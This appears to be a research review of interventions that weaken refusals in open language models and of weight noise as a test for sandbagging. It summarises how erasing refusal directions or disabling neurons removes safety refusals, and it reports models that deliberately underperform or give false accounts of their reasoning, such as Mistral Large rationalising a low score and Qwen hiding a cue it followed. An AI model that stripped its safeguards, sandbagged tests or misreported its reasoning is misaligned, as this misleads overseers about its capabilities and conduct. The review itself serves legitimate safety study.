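In Qwen3-4B, the 50 highest-scoring neurons out of 350,208 all lay in the last fifth of the network. Disabling them reduced the logit gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Disabling 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When the researchers copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, the model refused all six harmless requests they tried.

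They also read the altered model's replies to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. The form of the reply changed in 80% of cases. In 296 replies, the most common change, the model dropped the stock opening about being unable to assist and instead warned that the act was illegal and unethical and described the legal consequences. It complied with only three requests, and all three replies still contained disclaimers. A program that searches for stock refusals could have counted most of the 520 replies as successful attacks.

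The count of three harmful replies may be too low. Another 96 replies were classed as "unclear", and some of these began the requested story or article before changing course. One began an article presenting climate change as a myth. If all 96 counted as harmful, the rate would be 19% rather than 0.6%. The paper also reports that disabling the same neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the small set of prompts used to find them. That result would be very unlikely if the true rate were near 0.6%. However, that test used replies of only 60 tokens and probably counted anything that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

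### How thin the layer is

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, concludes that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" which an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. It compares relying on that layer to having a single firewall, and recommends external filters, which Palo Alto Networks sells. The post reports that 80% of replies changed form but omits that the model complied only three times.

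The paper describes the same result under the heading "A Thin Template Layer Over Robust Safety". It says the 50 neurons control the stock wording that training added. Beneath that wording, it says, the model has a tendency to warn about harm, which survived the removal of 500 neurons, and factual knowledge that it uses to argue against harmful premises. The paper describes its method as poorly suited to attacks. The evidence fits the paper's reading better than the post's, although the 96 unclear replies show that the safety behaviour beneath the template is less robust than the heading suggests.

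Unit 42 also proposes scoring models' fragility with the FFN/Skip ratio, which compares what the last layer adds to the logit gap with what the residual stream already carries into that layer. Across 13 models, the ratio explained 81% of the variation in how far the gap fell when Liu, Li and Wu disabled the neurons they had found. The drop ranged from 61% in Qwen3-4B to zero in Gemma-2-9B. However, the gap fell by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, even though their ratios were 0.62 and 0.20.

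The larger problem is that a high ratio doesn't show that a model will help with harmful requests. Qwen3-4B had one of the largest falls in the logit gap and still complied with very few requests. A high ratio does indicate that a model's refusal wording is easy to change, which matters to anyone who measures safety by that wording.

### The refusal direction

Interventions on a direction in the residual stream reach deeper than the wording. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

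r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

The result is the refusal direction. It differs between layers and token positions, so the researchers computed many candidates and kept the one that had the strongest effect on refusals with the least effect on other behaviour.

The direction r is a difference between average activations, so it could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes two tests of this. Erasing r from the residual stream made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse many of 100 harmless requests. With r added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

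Arditi and colleagues scored refusal phrases and harmful content separately, using Llama Guard 2 for the content. Both scores changed, so the models were producing unsafe text as well as dropping the stock refusal phrases. General ability barely suffered, with scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a science exam moving by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points in all five models.

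Erasing a direction probably has a stronger effect than disabling 50 neurons because it removes the signal regardless of which part of the model produced it. When only the neurons are disabled, other parts of the model can still produce the signal.

Even with the direction erased, Llama 2 7B behaved more safely when given its default system prompt, which contains safety rules. It produced harmful answers to 23% of HarmBench requests with the prompt and 80% without it. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the altered model had lost its trained refusals but could still follow a written instruction to be careful. Qwen 7B scored about the same with or without its short system prompt, which has no such instruction.

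### When one direction is not enough

A single direction accounts for much less of the refusal behaviour in some newer models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) looked for several directions at once in Qwen3 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, as judged by another language model, for each number of directions erased.

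| Model | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

The original difference-in-means direction did no better on the two larger models, at 7% and 6%. Even five directions left most of the 14B model's refusals in place, and the model's MMLU score fell for reasons Winninger couldn't explain. Either its refusals depend on more than five directions or the method picked the wrong ones.

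Size alone can't explain the difference, because Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction was sufficient in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The written reasoning may matter, because a model that processes a request over thousands of tokens has many chances to detect the harm again. Winninger removed most of the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason this way, by erasing one direction. But the small Qwen3 models also reason and were much easier to disrupt than the large ones, so size and reasoning may both contribute.

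The additional directions matter less than the main one. Erasing them while leaving the main direction in place had much less effect. Adding the main direction made Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests, while adding the second produced some refusals and then gibberish. The third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. These weaker directions may support refusal without being able to trigger it.

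Winninger considers measurement the study's main weakness. The judge's scores depend on its instructions, and even a human would struggle to grade some replies, such as a bomb recipe whose main ingredient is soap.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the directions seem to act on the same mechanism. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

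The number of directions involved in refusal may partly depend on how developers train refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make erasing one of them less effective. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same few words, training puts little pressure on the model to learn more than one way of producing them.

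### Steering vectors chosen for harmless purposes

Developers can unintentionally weaken refusals when they steer a model towards something useful. *Steering Externalities* tested two steering vectors, both built entirely from harmless data, on the 400 requests in HarmBench. The vector that made models reply in JSON, a structured data format, raised the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. The other made models more willing to answer, and raised the rate of Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%.

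The JSON result is the more informative of the two because JSON has no obvious connection with refusal. The researchers made the second vector by finding a direction that separates refusals of harmless requests from compliant answers and reversing it, so it's no surprise that the vector also weakened refusals of harmful requests.

The paper explains both results by treating refusal as a threshold on a weighted sum of activations, w·h. Adding αv to the activations shifts that sum by α(w·v), so v weakens refusals if w·v is negative, whatever v was meant to do. The same simple account predicts which refusals rounding errors flip.

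*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this idea on vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination in six models. For each vector, the researchers measured how fast the attack success rate changed as they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, then compared that slope with the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

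In five models, the correlation between slope and cosine was between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks succeed more often, and those pointing towards it made them succeed less often. Qwen2.5-3B showed no such relationship. The reported significance levels imply only about nine vectors per model, so one or two extreme vectors could strongly affect any single correlation. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because five models agree. In these tests, the prompt also told the model how to begin its reply, a simple jailbreak that made the effects of steering larger.

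The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in the attack success rate by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. If that part caused the effect, removing it should have made steering nearly harmless. In Qwen2.5-14B, under the same jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Overlap with refusal therefore predicts the harm very well but causes only a modest part of it. The paper offers two explanations for the rest. Refusal may occupy several directions, so that a vector perpendicular to one still overlaps with others, or later layers may turn a perpendicular vector into one that affects refusal. In either case, checking a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction gives a developer a useful warning, but removing the overlap doesn't make the vector safe.

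### Why random noise mostly misses a given direction

A random vector is equally likely to point towards or away from refusal, and its typical overlap with the refusal direction is easy to calculate. Let u be a random vector of length 1 in a stream d numbers wide, and let r̂ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The cosine between them is u·r̂. Rotating the axes doesn't change the cosine, so we can choose axes with r̂ as the first. The cosine is then u₁, the first entry of u.

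Because u has length 1,

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1.

A random direction favours no axis, so all d squares have the same average, which must be 1/d. The typical cosine, meaning the square root of the average square, is therefore

1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

for a stream 4,096 wide. Its distribution is close to Gaussian, so only about one random vector in 370 has a cosine beyond ±3/64. Even the best-aligned of a thousand would probably reach only about 0.05. Half of all random vectors point slightly towards refusal and would strengthen it.

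If refusal occupies k perpendicular directions instead of one, the typical overlap is √(k/d) by the same argument, or 3.5% for five directions. Refusal would have to occupy about 400 directions for the typical overlap to reach 31%. The few extra directions that Winninger found therefore only slightly increase the overlap between random noise and refusal.

The calculation also affects how to interpret small cosines. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) found a way to control refusal that moved activations far from the refusal direction. The paper avoids concluding that refusal has many dimensions, because any two directions chosen independently in a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The same caution applies to the harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues found to be almost perpendicular to refusal.

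Winninger erased up to ten random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B, and their refusal rates didn't change, as the calculation predicts. One random direction typically carries about 1/64 of the residual stream's length, and ten carry about 5%, so erasing them removes very little. But in Qwen3 1.7B, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 45%. A drop in refusals after an intervention on a small model may therefore come from general disruption, and researchers need a random control to rule that out.

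### What random vectors do instead

Adding random vectors makes models comply with a few percent of harmful requests. Something other than a direct push against refusal must cause this, because a random vector would typically have to be 64 times as long as the refusal vector r to push as hard along r̂ as r does. Assuming r is a fifth as long as the residual stream, the random vector would have to be about 13 times as long as the stream. Korznikov and colleagues saw refusals fail when the added vector was only half to three-quarters as long as the stream. At that length, the push along r̂ could matter only for requests that the model was already close to answering.

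Part of the effect probably comes from the rescaling before each block, which weakens the refusal signal by 20% when the random vector is three-quarters as long as the stream. The direct push from overlap is typically 0.75/64 of the stream's length, or about 6% of r in the same example. Rescaling would therefore weaken the signal about three times as much as overlap does. But it would do so by nearly the same amount for all random vectors of equal length, so it would not explain why different vectors defeated different requests in the experiments.

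A more general calculation allows for such differences. Let F(h) be the logit gap for one request, as a function of the activations h at the layer where the vector v enters. For a small v,

F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + g·v,

where g is the gradient of F. This g includes every route by which a change at that layer can affect the first word of the reply. One route might be a detection head that overlooks the harmful word, and another a neuron that normally amplifies the alarm. It need not point along the refusal direction, and it can differ from one request to the next. A vector perpendicular to r can then still defeat a refusal, and success on one request reveals little about the next, as Korznikov and colleagues found.

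A random v typically has a cosine of only 1/64 with g, so a vector pointing along g needs just 1/64 of v's length to have the same effect. But the random vectors in these experiments were very long. One three-quarters as long as the residual stream would have the same effect as a vector along g with about 1.2% of the stream's length. The formula is only a rough guide for vectors this long, because they also change how attention heads and neurons respond.

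Researchers could test these explanations by adding random vectors at one layer and measuring the refusal signal in later layers. If rescaling causes most of the damage, vectors of the same length should weaken the signal by similar amounts. If disrupting particular heads and neurons causes it, the drop in signal should vary with both the vector and the request, and restoring the detection heads' original output should bring back some of the lost refusals.

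## Weight noise that raises the scores of models hiding their ability

Random noise can disrupt trained behaviours, including refusals and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Disrupting sandbagging should raise the model's score. AI companies and governments use test results to judge how dangerous a model is, so a developer could benefit if its model scored badly on, say, a test of biological weapons knowledge. A model that could tell when it was being tested might also sandbag on its own.

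Tice and colleagues proposed using weight noise to catch models that hide their ability. They posted a first version in December 2024 and published an expanded version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### Why noise might raise a score

The method rests on two assumptions. Noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best, and it should sometimes disrupt sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) while leaving part of the model's ability intact. If both hold, a score that rises under noise suggests that the model was sandbagging. In support of the second assumption, an early workshop paper by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment* (2024), suggested that sandbagging may add a layer of complexity to answering, which would make it less stable than answering honestly.

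A simple formula shows what has to happen. Suppose that at some noise level the sandbagging fails on a share q of the questions. The model answers those with whatever accuracy a it has left, and it scores b, its original low score, on the rest. Its total score is

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

With b = 10%, q = 80% and a = 70%, the score is 58%, so the noise has exposed most of the hidden ability. If the noise that breaks the sandbagging also destroys the ability, a falls to 25%, the accuracy of random guessing on a four-option test. The score is then 22%, more than double the original 10%, even though the noise has destroyed the ability.

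The first assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Gan and Isola found that many random changes with σ = 0.001, well inside the range that Tice and colleagues used, improved the scores of ordinary Qwen models. A rise in score therefore has to be large to count as evidence of sandbagging.

### Three ways to make a model underperform

In the prompted setting, Tice and colleagues instructed the models to do badly. They told Llama 3 8B to get about three quarters of its answers wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3 models needed a stronger prompt, which said that the future of humanity depended on their getting the vast majority wrong. They told the honest versions to answer as well as they could. The tests were reduced versions of MMLU, AI2 (grade-school science questions) and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. All three have four options per question.

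The sandbagging prompt's extra length could have affected the scores by itself. To rule this out, the researchers also gave Llama 3 8B a prompt that capped the share of correct answers at x%, so that only x differed between versions. Noise raised the score for every cap below 70%. Higher caps had no effect, since the model could reach only about 75% without one.

A password-locked model has underperformance trained into its weights. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They train a strong model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. For example, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model to imitate Pythia-1B's poor programs unless the prompt contained the password. Because the password restores the ability,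 researchers know the ability is still there and can measure how much of it another method recovers.

The first version of the noise paper tested one such model, a Mistral 7B that hid its knowledge of WMDP subjects. The plotted noise levels went only up to σ = 0.00075, less than a tenth of the usual range, and two noise draws at these levels raised the score. The hiding behaviour is probably a shallow addition to the model, since so little noise can disturb it.

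The third setting is the closest to the concern that motivated the research. The model is in an environment where a low score is to its advantage, but nobody tells it to do badly. The published version tested Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, in this setting.

### The sweep and the improvement ratio

Tice and colleagues ran five sweeps per measurement, because some noise draws fail to raise the score. In each sweep, they scored the model at about 100 noise levels up to σ = 0.01. According to the December 2024 text, the seed fixes one random vector per sweep, and σ scales it up, so the noise is not redrawn at each level. One measurement therefore consists of about 500 scores along five random directions.

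They reduce each measurement to a single number, the improvement ratio:

φ = (best score at any σ in any of the five sweeps) / (score without noise).

A model that never improves under noise has φ = 1. The ratio can't fall below 1, because the candidates for the best score include the score at σ = 0.

For each combination of five models and three tests, they took five complete measurements with the sandbagging prompt and five with the honest one. They then compared the two sets of ratios with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, and corrected for making 15 comparisons.

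An auditor needs permission to alter the weights but doesn't need to know what they are, so an outsider could use the method without seeing a company's model in full. The paper also calls the method unsupervised, meaning that it needs no examples of correct behaviour to train on, unlike fine-tuning, its main rival. Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock a model by fine-tuning it on a single good demonstration when the task called for a long answer, though MMLU took a few hundred. Computing φ for the noise method still requires an answer key, because φ is a ratio of accuracies.

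### Noise through a low-rank adapter

The noise can also enter through low-rank adapters, which developers normally use to fine-tune a model with little memory. For a weight matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank r = 8 consists of a tall matrix B with 8 columns and a wide matrix A with 8 rows. The model computes with

W + (1/r) × BA.

If A and B hold random numbers instead of trained ones, the adapter adds noise. This takes 65,536 random numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

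The adapter needs its own noise scale, s, which should give the same disturbance per weight as direct noise of scale σ. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products of two independent Gaussian numbers. One product has variance s² × s² = s⁴, so the sum has variance rs⁴. Dividing the entry by r divides its variance by r², which leaves s⁴/r. Setting this equal to σ² gives

s⁴ = rσ², so s = r^(1/4) × √σ.

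This is the conversion between direct and adapter noise given earlier.

Adapter software usually multiplies BA by a setting divided by r, so the conversion is correct only when that setting is 1. Without scaling, the standard deviation of each entry would be √r × s² = rσ, which is eight times too large. A nominal σ of 0.002 would then be 0.016 in practice, well past the point where models stop producing sensible text.

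Even with the right scaling, the two kinds of noise affect some inputs very differently. Direct noise on this matrix has a total length of 4,096σ, and the input it amplifies most gets an error of about 128σ per unit of input length. The adapter's noise has the same total length but is confined to eight directions, so an input along any one of them gets an error of about 4,096σ/√8 ≈ 1,450σ per unit, or 11 times as much.

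The difference in size has little effect on a generic input. Only √(8/4,096), or 4.4%, of such an input's length lies along those eight directions, so the error is 4.4% of 1,450σ, or 64σ, the same as direct noise would cause. An input that lies along one of the eight gets an error about 23 times as large. The output error also stays within eight dimensions.

Adapter noise is also less predictable, because its squared error for a given input depends on eight random numbers instead of thousands. The error typically varies by about 50% between draws, compared with 2% for direct noise. Since φ takes the best result from several draws, this variation could help the method find a draw that works, even at the same average noise strength.

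### What the sweeps found

The table gives some of the ratios from the first version. The last column, calculated for this report, is 25% divided by φ. If a model's score without noise was at or below that figure, its best score under noise was no better than guessing.

| Model | Test | φ, honest | φ, sandbagging | Starting score at which the best is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AI2 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 12.7% |
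| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 | 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 1.00 | 1.27 | 19.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | 1.03 | 10.29 | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.58 | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AI2 | 1.00 | 2.74 | 9.1% |

The sandbagging ratio was significantly higher than the honest one in all 15 combinations of model and test. The highest honest ratio was 1.074 and the lowest sandbagging ratio was 1.178, so a cutoff of about 1.1 would have separated the two groups completely. This is the best evidence for the method, and it holds across three families of models.

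We can work out the final scores behind two of the ratios because the reduced AI2 test has 100 questions, so each score is a whole number of percentage points. Phi-3-medium's ratio, 10.286 to three decimals, is an average of five measurements and fits only a starting score of 7% and an average best score of 72%. The ratio for Llama 3.1 70B comes from a single measurement and fits only a rise from 19% to 52%. Both models finished far above the 25% expected from guessing, so noise exposed real knowledge in both.

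The password-locked Mistral's ratio of 2.737 matches, to three decimals, the ratio for Llama 3.1 70B on AI2, even though both the model and the test are different. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. At that ratio, a locked model that started near 25% would have finished at 68%, but one that started at 9% would only have reached chance.

### The classifier and the number of draws

Tice and colleagues trained a small decision-tree classifier to label a model as sandbagging or honest from the improvement ratio alone. In the first version of the paper, it correctly labelled every case it hadn't been trained on, including the 70B Llama, the password-locked Mistral and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. In the published version, its accuracy is 96.2%.

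How useful that accuracy is depends on how common sandbagging is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models sandbag and that the classifier mislabels 3.8% of both the sandbagging and the honest models. It would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 37 honest models, so only about one in three flagged models would be sandbagging. A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate further, for example with fine-tuning, but not proof of sandbagging.

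The published version also reports that one noise draw is enough 61% to 100% of the time. At 61%, five independent draws would all fail less than 1% of the time (0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009), which is a good reason to use five. "One draw" is a little misleading, though, because each draw still takes the best result from about 100 noise levels. An auditor who added noise once, at a single σ, should expect to succeed less often.

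Because so few draws are needed, the researchers suspect that the sandbagging in their experiments is fairly superficial. Underperformance that developed over a long training run might be built into the weights more robustly, and they suggest trying many more draws in that case.

### Mistral Large without an instruction to fail

Mistral Large solved 20 of 30 problems in the environment that rewarded a low score. Two copies with noise added to their weights solved all 30. The original model's written reasoning included rationalisations for doing badly, which were absent from the noised copies' reasoning. Tice and colleagues describe the result as eliciting the model's full performance.

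Luck is an unlikely explanation. If a copy still had a two-in-three chance of solving each problem, it would solve all 30 about five times in a million, and the chance that at least one of 500 such copies would do so is only 0.3%. Guessing could raise the score only if the problems were multiple choice, and even then it would almost never get all 30 right. In these respects the result is stronger than most of the ratios in the table, although it comes from one model in one environment.

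It is less clear what the noise disrupted. It may have weakened the model's tendency to act on the incentive, or it may have slightly impaired its reading comprehension, so that it missed the incentive or failed to connect it with the problems it was given. Either would remove the rationalisations and restore the score. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the noised copies what the environment rewards. If the copies can still explain that a low score would benefit them, but solve every problem anyway, then the noise has changed what the model does with the information.

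The distinction matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what the model can do than to someone predicting whether noise will work on other models. If a model's underperformance doesn't depend on anything in the prompt, noise can't raise its scores by making it miss part of the prompt.

### Taking the best of 500 scores

The improvement ratio has weaknesses that would remain even if the theory behind it were right. The first is that it uses the highest score among the noised copies. Suppose an honest model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and that on ten of the questions any noise makes its answer equally likely to be right or wrong. The score of a noised copy then has a standard deviation of √(10 × ½ × ½), about 1.6 points. The highest of 500 independent draws from a bell curve is about three standard deviations above the average, so the best copy gains between four and five points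 and φ is about 1.06.

That is close to what the honest models scored, so taking the maximum of many scores is enough to explain their small gains. If each sweep rescales one random vector, the 500 scores in a real measurement are not independent, which reduces this effect somewhat. But even with only 100 independent scores, the maximum would be 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

A chance gain of the same size produces a larger ratio when the starting score is low. Five extra points raise a score of 75% by a factor of 1.07 but a score of 20% by a factor of 1.25. A sandbagging model has a low starting score by definition, so its ratio would be higher than an honest model's even if noise recovered none of its hidden ability. The t-test shows that the ratios differ reliably, but they would do so whether or not noise recovered any ability. Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1.18 on WMDP is small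 enough that dividing by a low starting score might fully explain it.

### Falling back to guessing

A larger distortion arises when a model starts below chance. Suppose a model told to fail scores 8% on four-option questions, which it can do only by recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them. If noise destroys everything the model knows but leaves it able to name a letter, it will score about 25%. Then φ = 25/8 ≈ 3.1, which is higher than most of the ratios in the table.

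Taking the best score inflates the ratio further. On 100 questions, the scores of guessing models have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the best of 100 guessers would get about 36%, and the best of 500 about 38%. With a starting score of 8%, that gives a ratio of about 4.5 or more. On BoolQ, which has only two options, guessing earns 50%, so a model that started at 40% and lost all its knowledge would have φ = 1.25, close to the reported 1.259.

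A ratio that comes from guessing can still be a useful warning, because an honest model doesn't score 8% on a four-option test. But the low score gives that warning without any noise. A model that guessed on 100 questions would get seven or fewer right about three times in a million, so Phi-3-medium's 7% without noise was already strong evidence that it knew the answers, provided it was naming valid options. Adding noise also showed that the model could score 72%.

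An honest model can also trigger a false alarm. A small model that finds a test too hard might score 25% by guessing. Noise changes its guesses on each attempt, and the best of several hundred attempts reaches 36% to 38%, which gives φ ≈ 1.5. That is far above the cutoff of 1.1 and higher than the ratios of several sandbagging models in the table. The honest models in the study don't seem to have been guessing like this, since their ratios stayed so close to 1. But an auditor testing for dangerous knowledge would often face this problem, because most models are expected to know little about the subject.

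### Chance, full recovery and the ratio compared

Published accuracies from another experiment show how much the ratio can leave out. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used weight noise as one of several baselines for their method, which trains small adjustments to a few attention heads on correct answers. They told four models to underperform and chose the settings for every method using 400 MMLU questions separate from the test, so the test scores are not the best of many attempts. The table shows the results on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the AI2 science questions. The starting scores, the ratios and the last column are this report's calculations. The last column gives the gain from noise as a share of the gain from training.

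| Model | Start | With noise | Ratio | After training | Share recovered by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.8% | 74.7% | 4.2 | 89.1% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% | 30.3% | 4.7 | 87.4% | 29% |
| Mistral 24B | 16.5% | 45.5% | 2.8 | 89.9% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 53.3% | 1.1 | 81.1% | 17% |

Llama has the highest ratio and Qwen the second highest, but noise brought Qwen most of the way to its full score and left Llama, on average, about five points above guessing. Llama's five trials varied by around 30 points, so some copies probably recovered a good deal while others stayed near zero. On WMDP, noise raised Llama's score from 14.5% to 24.7%, a ratio of 1.7, but the result is no better than chance.

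GPT-OSS-20B only partly followed the instruction to underperform and still scored 47.5% before noise was added, so it had less hidden ability to recover. Adding noise recovered little of it and lowered the model's score on the other two tests. A sandbagging model with φ near 1 looks exactly like an honest one, so a flat score under noise doesn't rule out sandbagging.

Training is an imperfect measure of hidden ability, because it might teach a model something new. But a handful of demonstrations is unlikely to teach much science, and the trained scores are what we would expect of models this size. Noise raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 19% to 52%. If that model could have reached about 87%, like its close relative in the table, noise recovered about half of its hidden ability. Noise recovered little from the password-locked models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested.

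### How the model gets its answers wrong

Guessing can inflate the ratio if the model underperforms by avoiding right answers, because its score then starts below chance, but not if it ignores the question, because its score then starts at chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the noise experiments, using 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question.

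When told to underperform, the model chose option E 51% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. Cacioli then rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. The model still chose E half the time. It got 72% of the questions right when the correct answer was E, nearly twice its honest score, and only 4% when it was A. A model avoiding right answers would have chosen E less often when E was correct.

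The model gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37% of individual questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of choosing by position. Many of the other answers moved between E and its neighbours F and G, but the overall pattern of letters hardly changed. Two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction.

If Llama did something similar on the four-option tests, its starting score should have been near 25%, which would also have satisfied its instruction to get three quarters wrong. Switching to random guessing would then not change the score, so a high ratio would be good evidence of recovered knowledge. Llama's ratio of 1.97 on AI2 would mean a best score of about 49%, which is too high to reach by lucky guessing. On MMLU, its ratio of 1.45 would mean 36%, which the best of a few hundred guessing models could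 match.

Phi-3-medium, by contrast, started at 7%, below the chance level of 25%, so it must have been avoiding right answers. Noise could well have first pushed its score up towards 25%, and only the rise beyond that demonstrates knowledge. The same ratio therefore has to be interpreted differently for each model. Reporting each score next to the chance level avoids this problem.

### Better scoring, and harder tests

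The statistical weaknesses are easy to fix. An auditor can choose the noise draw and σ on half of the questions and report the score on the other half, so that picking the luckiest copy doesn't inflate the result. If the second score is still clearly above both the starting score and chance, the model had ability that its starting score didn't reflect. The auditor usually can't calculate the share of ability recovered, because that requires an estimate of the full score, but a lower bound on what the model can do is still useful for judging danger.

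It is less clear whether the method works when the answer is more than a single letter. Tice and colleagues warn that difficult benchmarks may depend on more complex and fragile abilities, which noise could destroy before it disrupts the sandbagging. Long answers also give a model other ways to do badly. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction on arithmetic word problems, reports gains for only some noise draws, in a model that mostly underperformed by skipping its reasoning.

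The method is also expensive for long evaluations, because a measurement with 500 scores means running the test 500 times. If a model works on a programming task for hours, an auditor could afford only a few noised copies and would have to choose σ in advance from a cheaper test. The paper describes the added computation as insignificant, and for short multiple-choice tests it was modest. All the experiments on the five main models took about 150 hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly $450.

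## Later tests of noise as a way to expose hidden behaviour

The small reproduction on arithmetic word problems shows how much the effect of noise depends on the way a model underperforms. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project from 2025, ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on the first 350 problems of GSM8K. One prompt asked for good work and another asked the model to be much less capable than normal, but both told it to reason step by step. The author then added weight noise at five scales, with ten random draws. Only some of the draws raised the underperforming model's score.

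Copies of the model with added noise scored lower the more often they skipped their reasoning and gave only an answer. With the ordinary prompt, the model rarely skipped its reasoning, however much noise was added. The noise therefore mainly affected whether the model started reasoning at all.

A few wrong answers were subtler. In one problem, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years for three hundred years. Each ship carries twice as many people as the last, and the monster eats 847 people in all. The correct equation is x + 2x + 4x = 847, so the first ship carried 121 people. The model instead wrote a sum with 300 terms, one for each year. A model this small could easily make that mistake by accident, so the error is weak evidence of deliberate failure.

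For some random draws of noise, adding a little lowered the score, but adding more of the same noise raised it. An auditor who stopped at the first decline would have missed the gain.

### Simple lies and locked mathematics

Fabien Roger, a co-author of the work on password-locked models, tested activation noise in 2025. Roger added random vectors of a chosen length to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 7 of 28, and sampled 64 answers for each vector. This is a form of fuzzing, named after the software-testing practice of feeding a program many random inputs to see what goes wrong. Most of the answers may be useless, but even one true answer is valuable if somebody can check it.

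Roger compared the random vectors with ones found by MELBO, a method that searches for vectors of a given length that change the model's later activations as much as possible. The search doesn't use any information about which answer the experimenter wants.

In one test, the model gave a false account of its reasoning. In the worked examples of a mathematics prompt, a small square marked each correct option. In the final question the square was next to a wrong option, and the model usually chose it. When asked why, it usually gave a mathematical justification and didn't mention the square. Under noise, it mentioned the square more often. When Roger removed the squares from the prompt, the model under noise never mentioned one, so the noise wasn't just making it talk about squares. MELBO vectors produced the true explanation more often than random vectors did.

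In another test, the user claimed to be four years old and asked how Santa makes presents. Noise made the model more likely to say that Santa is fictional. That answer is more truthful, but a parent might not want a young child to hear it.

Roger also told Qwen to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count. Noise had a large effect when the model had to answer immediately, but only a moderate one when it could write out its reasoning, partly because its tendency to work step by step already overrode the instruction.

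Noise did much worse on a password-locked model that had to write full solutions to competition mathematics problems. On 32 problems, it gave no improvement when the model always chose its most probable next token, and the best of 100 random vectors gave only a small improvement when the model sampled its tokens at random. A vector chosen by optimisation did better. MELBO's developer later reported that one raised a password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B from 3% to 23% on problems of this kind. A single vector could therefore recover some of the hidden ability, but random vectors seldom had the right direction.

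Even a small improvement might be useful in training, so Roger sampled 640 solutions with noise, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated the process. When tested without noise, the model did no better than one trained the same way without noise. Ordinary sampling already produces varied solutions, so noise helps only if it produces correct ones that sampling would have missed. It apparently produced too few of these.

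### Why a letter is easier to recover than a solution

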